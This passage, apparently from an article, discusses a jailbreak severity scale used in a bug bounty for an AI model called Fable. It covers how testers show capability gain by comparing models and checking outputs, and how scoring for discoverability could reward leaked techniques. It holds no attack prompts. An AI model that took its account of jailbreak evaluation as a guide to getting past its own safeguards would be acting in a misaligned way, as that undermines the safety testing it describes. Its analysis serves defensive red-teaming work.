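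El lado del mal also expects the scale to improve research, because many papers on jailbreaks measure success only by counting how many prompts from a standard list get through. To get a high rating on the CJS scale, a tester should also run the same task on several weaker models to show that they fail, try the technique on different targets, and check that the output works. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain if an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.

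This favours professional security researchers over people who are mainly good at persuading models. Suppose one tester gets Fable to explain a well-known attack in an amusing way, and another gets it to find a serious flaw that four other models missed. Only the second has shown a capability gain, though the first might get more attention on X. If Anthropic tied rewards to the scale, it would also discourage the trivial reports that have flooded other bounties.

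Testers have little reason to report a level 0 jailbreak, even though Anthropic may raise its level if it becomes dangerous in combination with another finding. Testers can't see what others have reported, so only Anthropic could spot such a combination, and only if testers keep reporting minor findings. A small fixed payment for any new and reproducible technique would give them a reason to.

Discoverability could create a worse incentive. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, while one already on the internet gets the maximum. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but if pay depended on the total score, testers who behaved responsibly would earn less than those whose methods had leaked. Anthropic could avoid this by leaving discoverability out when it calculates rewards, or by scoring it as if the technique had become public.
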